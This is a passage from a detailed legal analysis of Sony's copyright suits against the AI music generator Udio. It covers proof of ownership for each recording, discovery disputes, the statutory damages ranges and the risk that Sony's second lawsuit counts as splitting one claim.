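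Other judges have given weight to this sort of timing. *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation* (2025), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, was also a copyright case about AI training. The judge criticised a delay of more than a year but noted that discovery had several months left, unlike in cases where courts had refused leave to amend because of undue delay.

Even if Sony had asked in October, seven months earlier, Udio would still have had to examine the ownership of 30,000 recordings. Hellerstein objected to Sony multiplying the works "now, near the close of document discovery", so an earlier motion would have removed his concern about timing but not his other main concern, the amount of work. Sony's chances would have been better, perhaps about even, but the size of the list seems to have hurt Sony more than the date of the request.

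Later events also make the schedule look less tight than it did in June. By the time Music Business Worldwide reported the ruling, the deadline for document production had moved from June 26 to August 25, and discovery was still under way in early December. Some of the extra time Sony wanted would therefore have overlapped with a delay that happened anyway. Hellerstein could not have known how long discovery would last, and ownership disputes over 30,000 recordings might have extended it further. But he had kept the case small so that fair use could be decided early, and it was still undecided five months after his order.

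## Why each recording needs its own proof of ownership

A copyright plaintiff has to prove its case separately for each work, which largely explains the extra work that Hellerstein expected from a longer list. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a dispute over copied telephone directory listings, the Supreme Court said the plaintiff must show that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of the work.

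A studio recording is nearly always original enough, so to meet the second requirement Sony has to show that Udio copied that particular recording. The fingerprint matches are good evidence of copying, but Sony needs documents to prove ownership. If it can't prove that it owns a recording, its claim over that recording fails, whether or not the copying was fair use.

### The papers behind one recording

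The first document is usually a registration certificate from the Copyright Office. UMG Recordings' *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Clarification* (2025) gives the example of registration SR 55-647, for "Born in the U.S.A." The registration lists Bruce Springsteen as the artist, May 1984 as the date of first publication, and a catalogue number. If the owner registers a recording within five years of publication, courts presume that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate, including who owns the copyright, are true. The defendant can rebut that presumption with evidence.

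The certificate doesn't contain any audio. The deposit copies that the owner sends to the Copyright Office show which version it registered.

One way a label can own the copyright in a recording is as a work made for hire, where the law treats the label as the author from the start. This applies to work that employees create as part of their jobs, and to commissioned work in nine categories listed in the Copyright Act, which do not include sound recordings. In a joint letter to Hellerstein (UMG Recordings and Udio, 2025), Udio argued that a recording can qualify only if the artist was the label's employee. The labels replied that a recording can also qualify as part of a compilation or another collective work, both of which are among the nine categories.

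The other way is an assignment, in which the artist owns the copyright first and transfers it to the label. The labels said their contracts typically include an assignment as a backup in case the work-for-hire clause fails. Under such a contract, the label owns the recording either way, at least initially. The difference matters more for older recordings, because artists who assigned their US rights in 1978 or later can generally reclaim them after 35 years, unless the recording was a work made for hire.

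The major companies also acquired many of their older recordings by buying the labels that first released them. If the certificate is in the name of one of those labels, Sony must document every transfer from that label to itself. Lawyers call this sequence the chain of title, and one undocumented transfer can leave Sony unable to prove that it owns the recording.

For recordings made before February 15, 1972, a schedule listing the title, artist and rights owner replaces registration, and the owner does not have to deposit a copy. The presumption of ownership comes with registration certificates, so a schedule is a weaker starting point for proving ownership. US rights in any of these recordings published before 1926 have expired.

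### The 2025 dispute over documents

Udio asked the labels for their ownership documents in September 2024. The labels wanted to wait until they had searched the training data and settled the final list of recordings, so they could produce everything at once. Udio refused. In February 2025, three days after Udio sent them a draft motion, the labels agreed to produce registrations, pre-1972 schedules and some chain-of-title documents.

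The sides still had two disagreements when they wrote to Hellerstein on March 4. Udio wanted the deposit copies and the artists' contracts for recordings registered as works made for hire. In the letter, the labels said their list contained 1,670 recordings, which confirms the count reported in 2024.

Udio argued that it needed the deposit copies to distinguish similar recordings of the same song, such as Taylor Swift's two versions of "Love Story". Udio could not tell whether the recordings the labels had sent to Audible Magic were the ones they had registered.

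The labels answered that they register, release and send to Audible Magic the same recordings, so a match is enough to identify the registered work. They cited *UMG Recordings v. Grande* (2024), in which a federal appeals court allowed a jury to rely on Audible Magic's results without hearing the deposit copies. An expert in that case put the service's error rate at about one in three billion, and the defendant offered no evidence against that estimate. Such a low rate makes a wrong match seem very unlikely, but it doesn't address Udio's concern that the labels might have registered a different version. Udio pointed out that the defendant in *Grande* never asked for the deposit copies during discovery.

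Finding the copies would also have taken a lot of work. Universal said it might have to search tens of thousands of uncatalogued boxes in off-site vaults. The Copyright Office does not keep every deposit, so requesting copies from it would not always work.

The labels called Udio's request for the contracts a "sideshow" that would lead to "mini trials" over ownership. They noted that Udio had said the labels probably control well over 75% of the recordings Americans listen to. That is good evidence that Udio copied many of their recordings, but market share doesn't show who owns any particular one. Udio also responded persuasively about the burden, pointing out that one contract can cover many recordings and that the whole list involved fewer than 100 artists.

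Hellerstein sided with Udio on both requests on April 8, 2025. Two days later, Suno (2025) sent the order to the judge in its own case, quoting Hellerstein's statement that "each copyright must be proven on its own". Hellerstein considered the deposit copies the best evidence of what the labels had registered. According to Udio's *Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc.'s Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion* (2025), he found that the labels' proposed alternatives were "not the best evidence of ownership".

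The labels then told him that they could not produce the deposit copies because they had given them to the Copyright Office. They offered digital copies instead, with sworn statements that these were identical to the deposits. Udio objected that the labels would find the digital copies with little more than a keyword search, and that the people signing the statements had not made the original deposits.

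The labels also said that the Massachusetts court had just adopted the same solution in the Suno case. The court's written note of that hearing, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *UMG Recordings seeks clarification from court re* (2025), is more limited. The court wanted both sides to have equal access to the deposits as far as possible, but the note does not mention sworn statements. It also records that the parties expected to reach their own agreement on the artists' contracts.

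On May 1, Hellerstein clarified that the labels should produce copies of the deposit copies. This was "probably a relief" to them, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Hellerstein clarifies UMG Recordings plaintiffs can produce copies of deposit copies* (2025). The labels had not asked him to change the part of his order about the artists' contracts.

Between the order and the labels' earlier promises, Sony had to produce the following for its share of the list:

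| Type of recording | Documents |
|---|---|
| Registered as a work made for hire, with Sony as author or owner | Registration, copy of the deposit, contract with the artist |
| Registered with Sony as owner, but not as a work made for hire | Registration, copy of the deposit |
| Registered in someone else's name | Registration, copy of the deposit, chain of title |
| Made before February 15, 1972 | Filed schedule, chain of title, evidence that copyright has not expired |

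In the March letter, Udio had said it would want ownership information for any recordings the labels added later. The labels had agreed only to discuss a "workable approach" once they knew how many there were. The order therefore gave Udio a strong argument for demanding the same documents for 30,000 more recordings, though Hellerstein could have set different terms for a much longer list.

### How long a review might take

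If one of Udio's lawyers needed 30 minutes to check the documents for each recording (an assumption, not an estimate from the case), a list of 333 would take about 167 hours, or roughly four weeks of full-time work. A list of 30,000 would take 15,000 hours, or almost nine months for ten lawyers working full time.

That calculation probably overstates the work because it assumes the lawyer starts again with every recording. The 2025 list had at least 17 recordings per artist on average. If one contract covered 17 recordings and took two hours to review, and each recording took five more minutes, 333 recordings would take about 68 hours. All 30,000 would take about 6,000 hours, or fifteen weeks for ten lawyers.

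Even the lower figure is well over the five weeks left for document production when Sony filed its motion. It also doesn't include the time Sony would need to collect the documents or that both sides would spend arguing about gaps in them.

In the Suno case, the labels spent four months checking around 15,000 recordings a month. The comparison is partial because the labels did not have to satisfy an opponent who wanted to see the contracts.

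### Ways to shorten the task

In the March letter, the labels proposed producing contracts for a sample of about 10% of the recordings, or 167 of the 1,670, with each side choosing half. They argued that the contracts have similar terms, so a sample would show whether there was a wider problem. If Udio found a problem, the two sides could discuss producing more contracts.

Udio replied that it could not judge the proposal until it saw the registrations, because it did not know how many recordings were works made for hire. Hellerstein then ordered the labels to produce all the contracts in that category. Suno took a firmer position in its brief of June 4, 2026, written by the law firm it shares with Udio. Suno argued that labels suing over 60,000 works must provide evidence for each one, and that sampling would be "unsupportable". It also cited a federal judge in California who told Epidemic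 Sound, a music company suing Meta, that bringing a mass infringement case did not reduce its burden of proof.

Sampling can show how common ownership problems are, but it can't identify every recording that has one. If 1% of a random sample had defective paperwork, a list of 30,000 would probably include about 300 such recordings, most of them still unidentified. The labels' proposal was weaker than a random sample because they would have chosen half of the recordings themselves. The proposal would make more sense as a first step, followed by a full check of any label or contract type that produced errors.

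A stipulation, in which both sides agree to treat a fact as proven, would save more work. The labels asked Suno for one in 2025, after the magistrate judge suggested running only a sample of the training data through Audible Magic. In return for accepting a smaller search, the labels wanted Suno to concede that they owned valid copyrights, eligible for statutory damages, in an unspecified number of additional works.

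The labels had a reason to ask, because a partial search would have been of little use if they still had to identify every recording and prove they owned it. But by agreeing, Suno would have conceded ownership of recordings that nobody had yet named. It refused, arguing that the labels were trying to avoid their burden of proof. The labels later claimed that Suno had admitted training on tens of millions of recordings they owned. Suno had said only that its tens of millions of training recordings "presumably included" some of theirs.

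A stipulation would be more reasonable once there was a list of recordings and Udio had seen the main documents. Udio could then accept the recordings it had no reason to question and dispute the rest. It would have little incentive to stipulate earlier, since Sony bears most of the cost of proving ownership.

The labels could also rely on registration certificates and the presumption they carry. They argued that it would be odd for an alleged infringer to challenge a transfer that the artist and the label both accept. Udio replied that it only wanted to check whether the labels owned the recordings they were suing over, not to undo any transfer. It cited *In re Napster* (2002), in which a federal judge ordered record companies to produce all their ownership documents for works registered as made for hire. The judge reasoned that a defendant who cannot see the documents has no real chance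 to rebut the presumption.

That is a strong argument for disclosure, but it doesn't mean the labels need a full trial on every contract. The presumption can still settle ownership where a timely certificate exists and the defendant finds nothing wrong. It would not help with late registrations or recordings made before 1972. Suno said reviewing the works already in its case had been more than "a box-ticking exercise", but the details are blacked out in the public version of its brief, so readers can't tell how serious the problems were.

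Finally, the labels suggested deciding fair use first. UMG Recordings argued in the Suno case that fair use and ownership are "easily separable", and Sony's proposed pause in the Udio case relied on the same idea. Under the labels' plan, Suno could still contest ownership of the recordings already in the case, and the court would deal with the rest after ruling on fair use.

Suno objected that the court would be giving an advisory opinion about works the labels might not own. It also noted that the judge had rejected a similar plan in October 2024, when the labels wanted to litigate fair use before proving ownership. The first objection seems overstated, because the original recordings already provided a real dispute and a judge can assume ownership for the sake of argument while deciding a defence.

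Suno's objection about market harm is stronger, because harm to the 560 works originally in that case would not necessarily prove harm to the 60,000 the labels wanted to add. The labels argue that AI-generated music competes with their recordings, so Suno said it needed royalty and consumption data for each recording. The labels had agreed to provide this data from eleven streaming and social media services for the original 560, but had not committed to doing so for the additional works.

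Sales data is probably much easier to produce than old contracts, because labels already track streams and royalties to pay their artists. It would be harder to work out whether AI music caused any change in those figures. The labels could rely less on this data by arguing mainly that Suno and Udio deprived them of licence fees, since AI companies can license whole catalogues at once.

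## How the number of recordings sets the possible damages

Statutory damages are attractive to Sony because its lost licence fees and Udio's profit from one recording among millions would both be hard to measure. Sony can choose statutory damages at any time before final judgment under the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 504* (2024).

### The range for each work

The ordinary range is $750 to $30,000 per work. If the plaintiff proves the infringement was wilful, the maximum rises to $150,000. If the defendant proves it did not know it was infringing and had no reason to think so, the minimum falls to $200. Sony has demanded a jury trial, and under the Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television*, either side can insist that a jury set the amount.

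A copyright owner can receive only one award per work, however many times the defendant copied it. If Udio copied a recording while downloading it, encoding it and later training another model, Sony would still receive a single sum for that recording. According to a 1976 congressional report on the law, the total increases with the number of works, but not with the number of owners, rights or registrations.

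| Amount per work | First lawsuit (333 recordings) | Second lawsuit (30,117 recordings) |
|---|---|---|
| $200 (innocent minimum) | $66,600 | $6.0 million |
| $750 (ordinary minimum) | $249,750 | $22.6 million |
| $30,000 (ordinary maximum) | $9.99 million | $903.5 million |
| $150,000 (wilful maximum) | $49.95 million | $4.52 billion |

These totals assume that every recording counts as a separate work and qualifies for statutory damages. Across the two lawsuits, Sony could seek at most about $4.57 billion, almost exactly what it could have sought in one case if Hellerstein had granted its motion.

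Under section 412 of the Copyright Act, the owner of a published work can get statutory damages only if it registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of first publication. A label that registered an old album only after Udio had copied it could still sue, but would have to prove its actual losses or Udio's profits. For recordings made before February 15, 1972, statutory damages are available only if the copying took place more than 90 days after the Copyright Office indexed the owner's schedule of recordings.

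Sony Music Entertainment does not give the dates of its registrations and schedules in the body of the second complaint. Those dates matter because Udio collected at least its original training data before its April 2024 launch. If a tenth of the 30,117 recordings had late paperwork, the ceiling would fall by about $450 million.

### Why the ceiling is a poor forecast

To collect $4.52 billion, Sony would have to defeat the fair use defence, prove that it owns all 30,117 recordings, show that the infringement of each was wilful, and persuade a jury to award the maximum for every one. A finding of wilfulness allows a higher award but doesn't require one, and the minimum stays at $750 per recording.

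Wilfulness generally means that the defendant knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. Sony argues that Udio knew training required permission, because Udio's own terms of service have required users to license their uploads for training since April 2024. Udio can reply that no court had ruled on generative AI training when it launched. Music Business Worldwide notes that two California judges have since found AI training on books transformative, which helps Udio argue that its view of the law was at least reasonable.

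A reasonable but mistaken belief in fair use could limit Udio's statutory damages to $30,000 per work, but Udio would still have to pay. Congress told courts to waive statutory damages for that kind of mistake only when the defendant is a nonprofit school, library or archive, or a public broadcaster. Udio also seems unlikely to qualify for the $200 minimum. Sony says it labels its official YouTube uploads with the copyright owner's name and the ℗ symbol for a protected recording, so Udio would struggle to show that it had no reason to suspect infringement.

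Between the minimum and the maximum, the law's only instruction is to choose a sum "the court considers just", according to *Mountainous Awards for Molehill Infringements*, a Texas Law Review article on excessive awards. Juries can consider evidence of actual losses and profits, but they don't have to tie the award to either. Two juries could hear the same evidence about Udio and reach totals hundreds of millions of dollars apart.

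### Does an album count as one work or twelve?

The statute treats all the parts of a compilation as one work when statutory damages are calculated. An album is a collection of separate recordings, so this rule could sharply reduce the number of awards. The Second Circuit has twice addressed whether an album's recordings count as one work.

*Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010) concerned two albums, "Songs for Dogs" and "Songs for Cats". According to the law firm Proskauer, the two songwriters behind them had registered both albums and, separately, several of the songs. The defendants sold digital copies, including individual tracks. The Second Circuit allowed only one award per album because the songwriters had issued the songs together as albums. The songwriters received $2,400 in total, according to *Record Album Only Supports One Statutory Damages Award*, on Eric Goldman's blog.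 One defendant had to pay $1,000 per album, and the other, an innocent infringer, had to pay $200 per album.

Six years later, in *EMI Christian Music Group v. MP3tunes* (2016), the Second Circuit allowed a separate award for each track that the labels had also issued as a single. The defendants were an online music storage company and its founder. The jury had found that every song could be bought individually on the date it was infringed. An executive testified that 95% to 98% of the EMI catalogue was sold this way, with the Beatles and Bob Seger among the exceptions.

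The decisions are compatible because both depend on how the copyright owner released the music, not on how the infringer copied it. But under the second decision, the first rarely applies to modern pop. *Another Tortured DMCA Online Safe Harbor Ruling*, also on Goldman's blog, concluded that the rule of one award per album seemed to be "now defunct", since labels sell virtually every modern song as a digital single.

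For a 12-track album, the difference is as follows:

| Treatment of the album | Ordinary minimum | Ordinary maximum | Wilful maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work | $750 | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| Twelve works | $9,000 | $360,000 | $1.8 million |

If Sony had issued three of the tracks as singles and the other nine only as part of the album, it would likely receive four awards, one for each single and one for the remaining tracks together. Sony therefore needs evidence that each recording was on sale individually when Udio copied it. It alleges that it has commercially exploited every listed recording "at all relevant times", but that does not establish that it sold them individually. Sony should usually be able to get this evidence from download stores and sales records, though that would be harder for recordings it released only as part of an album.

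Courts elsewhere disagree about whether an album earns one award or several. The Fifth Circuit (2024) counted five federal appeals courts that ask whether each part of a compilation has independent economic value, a test that favours record labels. It rejected that test in the labels' case against the internet provider Grande, whose subscribers had shared 1,403 recordings. A jury had awarded $33,333 for each recording, about $46.8 million in total (Complete Music Update, 2024). Grande argued that the recordings made up only 662 works, which would have reduced the total to $22.1 million at the same rate. The Fifth Circuit agreed that an album earns one award, but ordered a new trial on damages because no jury had decided how many works there were.

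Part of the Fifth Circuit's reasoning could be a problem for Sony. The labels in that case had registered nearly all the recordings as works made for hire. Because the artists were not the labels' employees, the court reasoned that the registrations could be valid only if the works were compilations or collective works, and a compilation qualifies for only one award. The labels also rely on the compilation category in the Udio case, so Sony might have to point to the album to prove ownership and to the individual track to calculate damages. It can probably do both under *MP3tunes*, because in New York the number of awards depends on how the label released the music.

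The *Grande* decision is no longer binding because the Supreme Court vacated the judgment in April 2026, for reasons unrelated to albums. On July 29, Grande Communications asked the appeals court to end the case in its favour in its *Letter Brief regarding Impact of Supreme Court's Decision in Cox Communications* (2026). The ratio of recordings to works in *Grande* is still a useful illustration. If the same ratio applied to Sony's 30,117 recordings, they would count as about 14,200 works, and the maximum damages would fall from $4.52 billion to $2.1 billion.

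### What courts and defendants have actually paid

The largest award in a comparable music case came from a lawsuit in which Sony was the lead plaintiff. In 2018, Sony, Universal, Warner and other rights owners sued Cox Communications, an internet provider. They said it had ignored more than 163,000 notices about subscribers illegally downloading music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case* (2026). In 2019, a jury in Virginia found that Cox had wilfully infringed 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or about $99,830 per work.

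Cox never had to pay that sum. In 2024, the Fourth Circuit upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to its subscribers' infringement, but rejected a second basis for liability and ordered a new trial on damages. Cox also argued that songs from the same album should share one award. The court did not decide that argument because Cox had not identified evidence that would let the jury tell which songs were from the same album. To make the same argument, Udio's lawyers would need to have such evidence about its recordings ready before a trial.

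On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court voted 9–0 to remove the remaining basis for liability. According to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the Court held that Cox had neither induced its users to infringe nor provided a service tailored to infringement. This reasoning offers Udio little help, because Sony accuses Udio itself of copying the recordings. The billion-dollar verdict is still evidence of how much a jury may award when the list of works is long and the jury believes the defendant acted wilfully.

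The nearest comparison from an AI case is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which Anthropic settled in 2025 by agreeing to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a library from pirate websites was not, so the payment was for pirated copies. Books qualified only if their owners had registered them in time, a condition much like the one in section 412. At $150,000 per book, the theoretical maximum was around $75 billion. The settlement was about 2% of that maximum and about four times the ordinary minimum.

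Applying these per-work figures to Sony's lists gives a more useful range than the statutory ceiling does:

| Source of the figure | Amount per work | 333 recordings | 30,117 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bryant*, non-innocent defendant | $1,000 | $333,000 | $30 million |
| *Bartz* settlement | about $3,000 | $1 million | $90 million |
| *Grande* verdict, later vacated | $33,333 | $11 million | $1.0 billion |
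| *Cox* verdict, later overturned | $99,830 | $33 million | $3.0 billion |

None of these figures is a prediction. The two highest came from verdicts that did not stand, and *Bartz* was a settlement over books. *Bartz* is probably the best guide to a possible settlement here, because it involved an AI company, a very long list of works and an accusation that the company had obtained them unlawfully. But a popular recording may be worth much more than an obscure book, and Sony would surely argue that its catalogue deserves a higher price.

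### The separate claim for circumvention

Sony also wants damages from Udio for allegedly bypassing YouTube's protections. A different part of the law sets these at $200 to $2,500 for each act of bypassing. If Udio did this once per recording, the range would be $66,600 to $832,500 for the 333 recordings, and $6.0 million to $75.3 million for the 30,117.

The maximum award for circumvention is one sixtieth of the maximum for wilful copyright infringement, but it applies to each act of circumvention rather than each work. If Udio downloaded an official video and a fan's upload of the same recording, Sony could argue that Udio circumvented YouTube's encryption twice, though Sony would receive only one award for the copying. The album rule does not apply to the circumvention claim, and neither does section 412, which covers only damages and legal fees for infringement.

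The parties could also disagree about what counts as one act of circumvention. YouTube encrypts the address of each media file, which supports counting each file separately, but Udio might argue that one automated run of its downloading tool was one act. The circumvention claim could become much more important if Udio won on fair use, because Sony maintains that fair use is no defence to circumvention.

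### Constitutional limits on large awards

The Constitution's guarantee of due process limits how much a court can make a defendant pay. In the main precedent for statutory damages, *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), a railway had overcharged two passengers by 66 cents each. The Supreme Court upheld awards of $75 each, more than a hundred times the overcharge. It held that a penalty violates due process only if it is "so severe and oppressive as to be wholly disproportioned to the offense" and obviously unreasonable.

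That standard gives Congress wide latitude. In *Capitol Records v. Thomas-Rasset* (2012), the Eighth Circuit upheld $222,000 against a woman who had shared 24 recordings online, or $9,250 each. But the judges looked at the total as well as the amount per recording. They added that if the labels had sued over a thousand recordings, a jury might well have considered the larger total when setting the amount for each.

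The Second Circuit has also suggested that due process might justify reducing a total built up from many small statutory awards. It did so in *Parker v. Time Warner Entertainment* (2003), a privacy case brought on behalf of a very large group of cable subscribers, but did not have to decide when a reduction would be justified. Sony could argue that its case is different because it is suing over its own recordings, not combining the claims of millions of people.

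Courts apply a stricter test to punitive damages, which have no fixed range. In *MP3tunes*, the trial judge cut a state-law punitive award from $7.5 million to $750,000 after weighing factors that included the actual harm, and the Second Circuit approved the result. Udio would probably want a court to compare statutory damages with actual harm in the same way. The licence fees it now pays other companies would then be an obvious benchmark. Under *Williams*, though, statutory damages can greatly exceed the plaintiff's loss.

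The ordinary minimum of $22.6 million for the second lawsuit would be very hard to challenge as excessive, since $750 for a commercial recording is modest. An award of $4.52 billion would be far easier to challenge, particularly if comparable licences had cost a small fraction of that. Sony's second list is about 90 times as long as its first, but Sony should not expect to collect 90 times as much, because a longer list gives a jury more reason to choose a lower amount per recording and a judge more reason to reduce the total.

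### How the count affects a settlement

Complete Music Update argued that any chance of a $4.5 billion bill gives Udio a strong incentive to negotiate a licence now. The strength of that incentive depends on the probability of losing as well as the size of the award. Suppose Udio thought it had a 30% chance of losing (nobody outside the company knows its estimate) and expected to pay $3,000 per recording if it did. The expected cost would be about $300,000 for the 333 recordings, probably less than the lawyers' bills for a trial, and $27 million for the 30,117 recordings. At the *Grande* rate of $33,333 per recording, the expected cost would be $3.3 million for the 333 recordings and $301 million for the 30,117.

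With only 333 recordings in the lawsuit, the possible copyright damages gave Udio little reason to settle. The greater dangers were a precedent against it and a court order restricting its use of Sony's music. Hellerstein's refusal kept Udio's maximum copyright exposure at $49.95 million for only three weeks, until the second lawsuit raised it to about $4.57 billion. Sony still has to keep that case from being dismissed.

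The higher number is less useful to Sony than it looks, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Music Business Worldwide put the maximum damages in the Suno case at more than $9 billion if the court allowed the longer list of recordings, while investors had valued Suno at $5.4 billion. A judgment that large would be more likely to bankrupt a start-up than to enrich the plaintiff. Sony would then have to compete with other creditors for whatever was left, and would lose a potential licensee. Sony might gain more from a demand that Udio could meet through payments over several years, or a share of its revenue, than from a larger judgment it could not collect.

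Each recording Sony adds also increases what it must spend to prove ownership. The court may order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees, so a longer case could leave either Sony or Udio with a larger bill. This gives Sony a reason to wait for a fair use ruling on the 333 recordings before spending heavily on the other 30,117. A win would make the larger claim much more credible in negotiations, while a loss could leave Sony with little leverage beyond the circumvention claim.

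## Sony's second lawsuit and the rule against splitting a claim

Sony filed the second lawsuit on July 20, 2026, three weeks after Hellerstein refused to expand the first. Suing again let Sony keep pursuing its claims over the other recordings, but it gave Udio a new defence. US courts generally expect a plaintiff to bring all claims arising from one set of events in a single case, and they can dismiss a second suit that breaks this rule.

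### What Sony filed

Ten Sony companies brought the case. Three are the plaintiffs from the first lawsuit, and the other seven are affiliates such as Alamo Records, Volcano Entertainment III and Zomba Recording. They are suing Udio and up to ten unnamed people or companies that they accuse of helping it copy the 30,117 listed recordings.

The complaint makes three claims, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again*. The first is for infringement of recordings made on or after February 15, 1972. The second covers older recordings, which the Music Modernization Act protects. The third is that Udio circumvented YouTube's encryption. Sony Music Entertainment alleges that "many (if not all)" of the copyrighted recordings in Udio's data came from YouTube, so the third claim may cover only part of the list.

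Sony wants a declaration that Udio infringed wilfully, along with damages, legal fees and interest. It also wants preliminary and permanent injunctions, which are court orders to stop the infringement. The damages depend on the list, but the injunctions would protect all of Sony's recordings, including those it did not list.

Much of the complaint repeats the first lawsuit, but it adds some newer evidence. For example, Sony quotes Sanchez, Udio's chief executive, as saying in May 2026 that more than 90% of users ask for a song in the style of a favourite artist or song. Sony cites this to show that Udio knows its users want output that resembles human-made music.

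Sony again calls its list an illustrative sample and reserves the right to expand it. That reservation has little legal force, and similar wording in the first lawsuit did not persuade Hellerstein. Under Rule 15, Sony can amend the new complaint once without permission, up to 21 days after Udio responds. Sony would have a weaker excuse for a late request to amend this time, because it had already searched Udio's training data when it filed the second lawsuit.

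### Why a plaintiff can't normally sue twice

A driver who wins a lawsuit over the damage to her car can't then sue the same person for the leg she broke in the same collision. Under the doctrine of claim preclusion, also called res judicata, a final judgment on the merits ends the whole claim between the parties, including parts the plaintiff could have raised but didn't.

The first lawsuit has no final judgment yet, so claim preclusion can't block the second one now. But under a related rule, a court can refuse to let a plaintiff split one claim between two pending lawsuits, because that would make the defendant fight the same dispute twice and could produce conflicting rulings.

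The Second Circuit applied that rule in *Curtis v. Citibank* (2000). Employees suing the bank for race discrimination asked to add more allegations, and the trial judge refused. They put the allegations into a new lawsuit, which the judge dismissed as duplicative. The Second Circuit agreed that plaintiffs have no right to pursue two cases over the same subject against the same defendant in the same court at the same time. But it revived the allegations about events after the first complaint, because plaintiffs don't have to update a complaint as new things happen.

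*Curtis* is a serious problem for Sony, which also sued again after a judge refused an amendment, but the decision doesn't require dismissal. The Second Circuit told judges to weigh fairness instead of applying a mechanical test. They can also pause the second case, combine it with the first, or dismiss it but let the plaintiff file again.

In *Northern Assurance v. Square D* (2000), the Second Circuit let an insurer sue Square D, a maker of electrical equipment, after a judge had refused to let the insurer add the company to an existing lawsuit. The judge had refused because the request was late. The Second Circuit allowed the separate suit because a plaintiff doesn't have to sue every possible defendant at once.

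The court distinguished that situation from one in which the plaintiff wants to add claims against a company it is already suing. If those claims arise from the same transaction, a final judgment in the first case bars them. The bar exists because the plaintiff had to bring all those claims together, not because the court refused to allow the amendment. The plaintiff's remedy is to appeal that refusal.

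Udio was already the defendant in the first lawsuit, so Sony can't rely on the outcome in *Northern Assurance*. A plaintiff in Sony's position can file a second case but may lose it if a court decides both lawsuits concern the same claim.

### One claim or 30,117?

Federal courts in New York decide this by looking at the facts behind the two cases. They ask whether those facts are related in time, place, origin or motivation, whether they could conveniently be tried together, and whether treating them as a unit fits the parties' expectations. A plaintiff can't avoid the rule just by choosing a new legal theory or remedy.

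Sony can argue that each recording is a separate claim because each has its own copyright, ownership documents and award of statutory damages. In *SEC v. First Jersey Securities* (1996), the Second Circuit asked whether the same evidence would support both claims and whether the facts essential to the second were present in the first. Proof that Sony owns one of the 333 recordings does not establish who owns a recording on the new list. Hellerstein had told the labels in 2025 that they must prove each copyright individually.

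Sony has a useful comparison in *Kearns v. General Motors* (1996), where the federal appeals court for patent cases held that each patent normally supports a separate claim, even against the same company. But two patents cover different inventions, and a court has to compare each one with the company's product. Udio allegedly treated all the recordings the same way, so *Kearns* supports Sony mainly on ownership.

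Udio can argue that building its training data was one transaction, because it gathered the recordings for the same purpose and Sony accuses it of using the same downloading tool and training process. Sony's lawyers also helped this argument when they wrote in the complaint that Udio's answer in the first lawsuit "admitted the essential facts underpinning the allegations in this case".

Both companies would have to argue against positions they took in May. Sony told Hellerstein that one court should hear all the recordings together because the same underlying facts applied to them. Udio replied that the new recordings would mean starting discovery again. Those arguments make it harder for either company to present its current position as obvious, though the positions are not flatly contradictory, since recordings can belong to one transaction and still be too numerous to add late.

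The test gives a mixed result here. The origin and purpose of the copying favour Udio. Convenience favours Sony, because Hellerstein had just found that adding the recordings to the first case would prolong it considerably. The parties' expectations could support either side, because Sony had warned since 2024 that its list would grow but had planned to expand it within the same lawsuit. Udio probably has the better argument that the copying was one transaction, but its advantage is too small to make dismissal of the second lawsuit likely.

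The seven additional labels could argue that they are not splitting a claim, since they were not plaintiffs in the first lawsuit when Sony filed the second. Preclusion generally binds only the parties to a case, but it can also bind companies that controlled the earlier case or whose interests a party represented. All seven are Sony subsidiaries with the same lawyers. In the complaint, the "Plaintiffs", a term that covers all ten companies, also say they first sued Udio in June 2024. A court would probably treat all ten as one group for this purpose.

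Sony has a stronger argument about anything Udio did after the first lawsuit began on June 24, 2024. In *Lucky Brand Dungarees v. Marcel Fashions* (2020), the Supreme Court said that claim preclusion generally does not bar claims based on events after the first complaint. Sony alleges that Udio still keeps the recordings and uses them to train new versions of its models. If Udio made new copies of the listed recordings after that date, Sony could sue over those copies even if a court barred its claims over the earlier ones. That could preserve much of the case's value, because Sony can get only one statutory award per recording, no matter how many times Udio copied it. But Sony would need evidence of which recordings Udio copied again, and when.

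### How far the judge's remark protects Sony

Sony's best answer to a claim-splitting defence is Judge Hellerstein's remark that nothing required Sony to enforce all its copyrights "in this lawsuit". Complete Music Update wrote that Sony took this to mean the judge was basically telling it to file another lawsuit if it wanted "mega-damages".

Sony could benefit from an established exception that lets a plaintiff bring a second case if the first court expressly reserved the plaintiff's right to do so. The *Restatement (Second) of Judgments*, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, includes it. Hellerstein's remark comes close to such a reservation, because it is hard to see what he could have meant except that Sony could sue separately. But he was deciding whether to allow an amendment, and in the quoted sentences he does not mention claim splitting or promise that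 a second case would survive a challenge.

Sony's lawyers overstate the remark when they write that the court "held only" that Sony did not have to sue over every work in the first lawsuit. The court mainly decided that adding the recordings would unfairly harm Udio. Sony can still use the remark to argue that it followed the judge's directions and did not try to evade his order.

The remark helps Sony most on fairness, which matters under *Curtis*. Udio opposed adding the recordings to the first lawsuit and won. If Udio then got the second lawsuit dismissed because Sony should have included them in the first, Sony would have no case in which to pursue them. A judge, especially Hellerstein, would have good reason to avoid that outcome.

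Udio must also raise the defence in time. Under the same *Restatement*, the rule does not apply if the defendant agrees to the splitting or effectively accepts it by failing to object. Opposing the amendment in May did not amount to agreement, but Udio could lose the defence if it answered the new complaint without objecting to the split.

### The three-year deadline

Sony could have tried to avoid having two lawsuits at once by waiting for the first to end. But section 507(b) of the Copyright Act requires a copyright owner to sue within three years after its claim "accrued", or legally arose, and that period kept running for recordings not listed in the first lawsuit.

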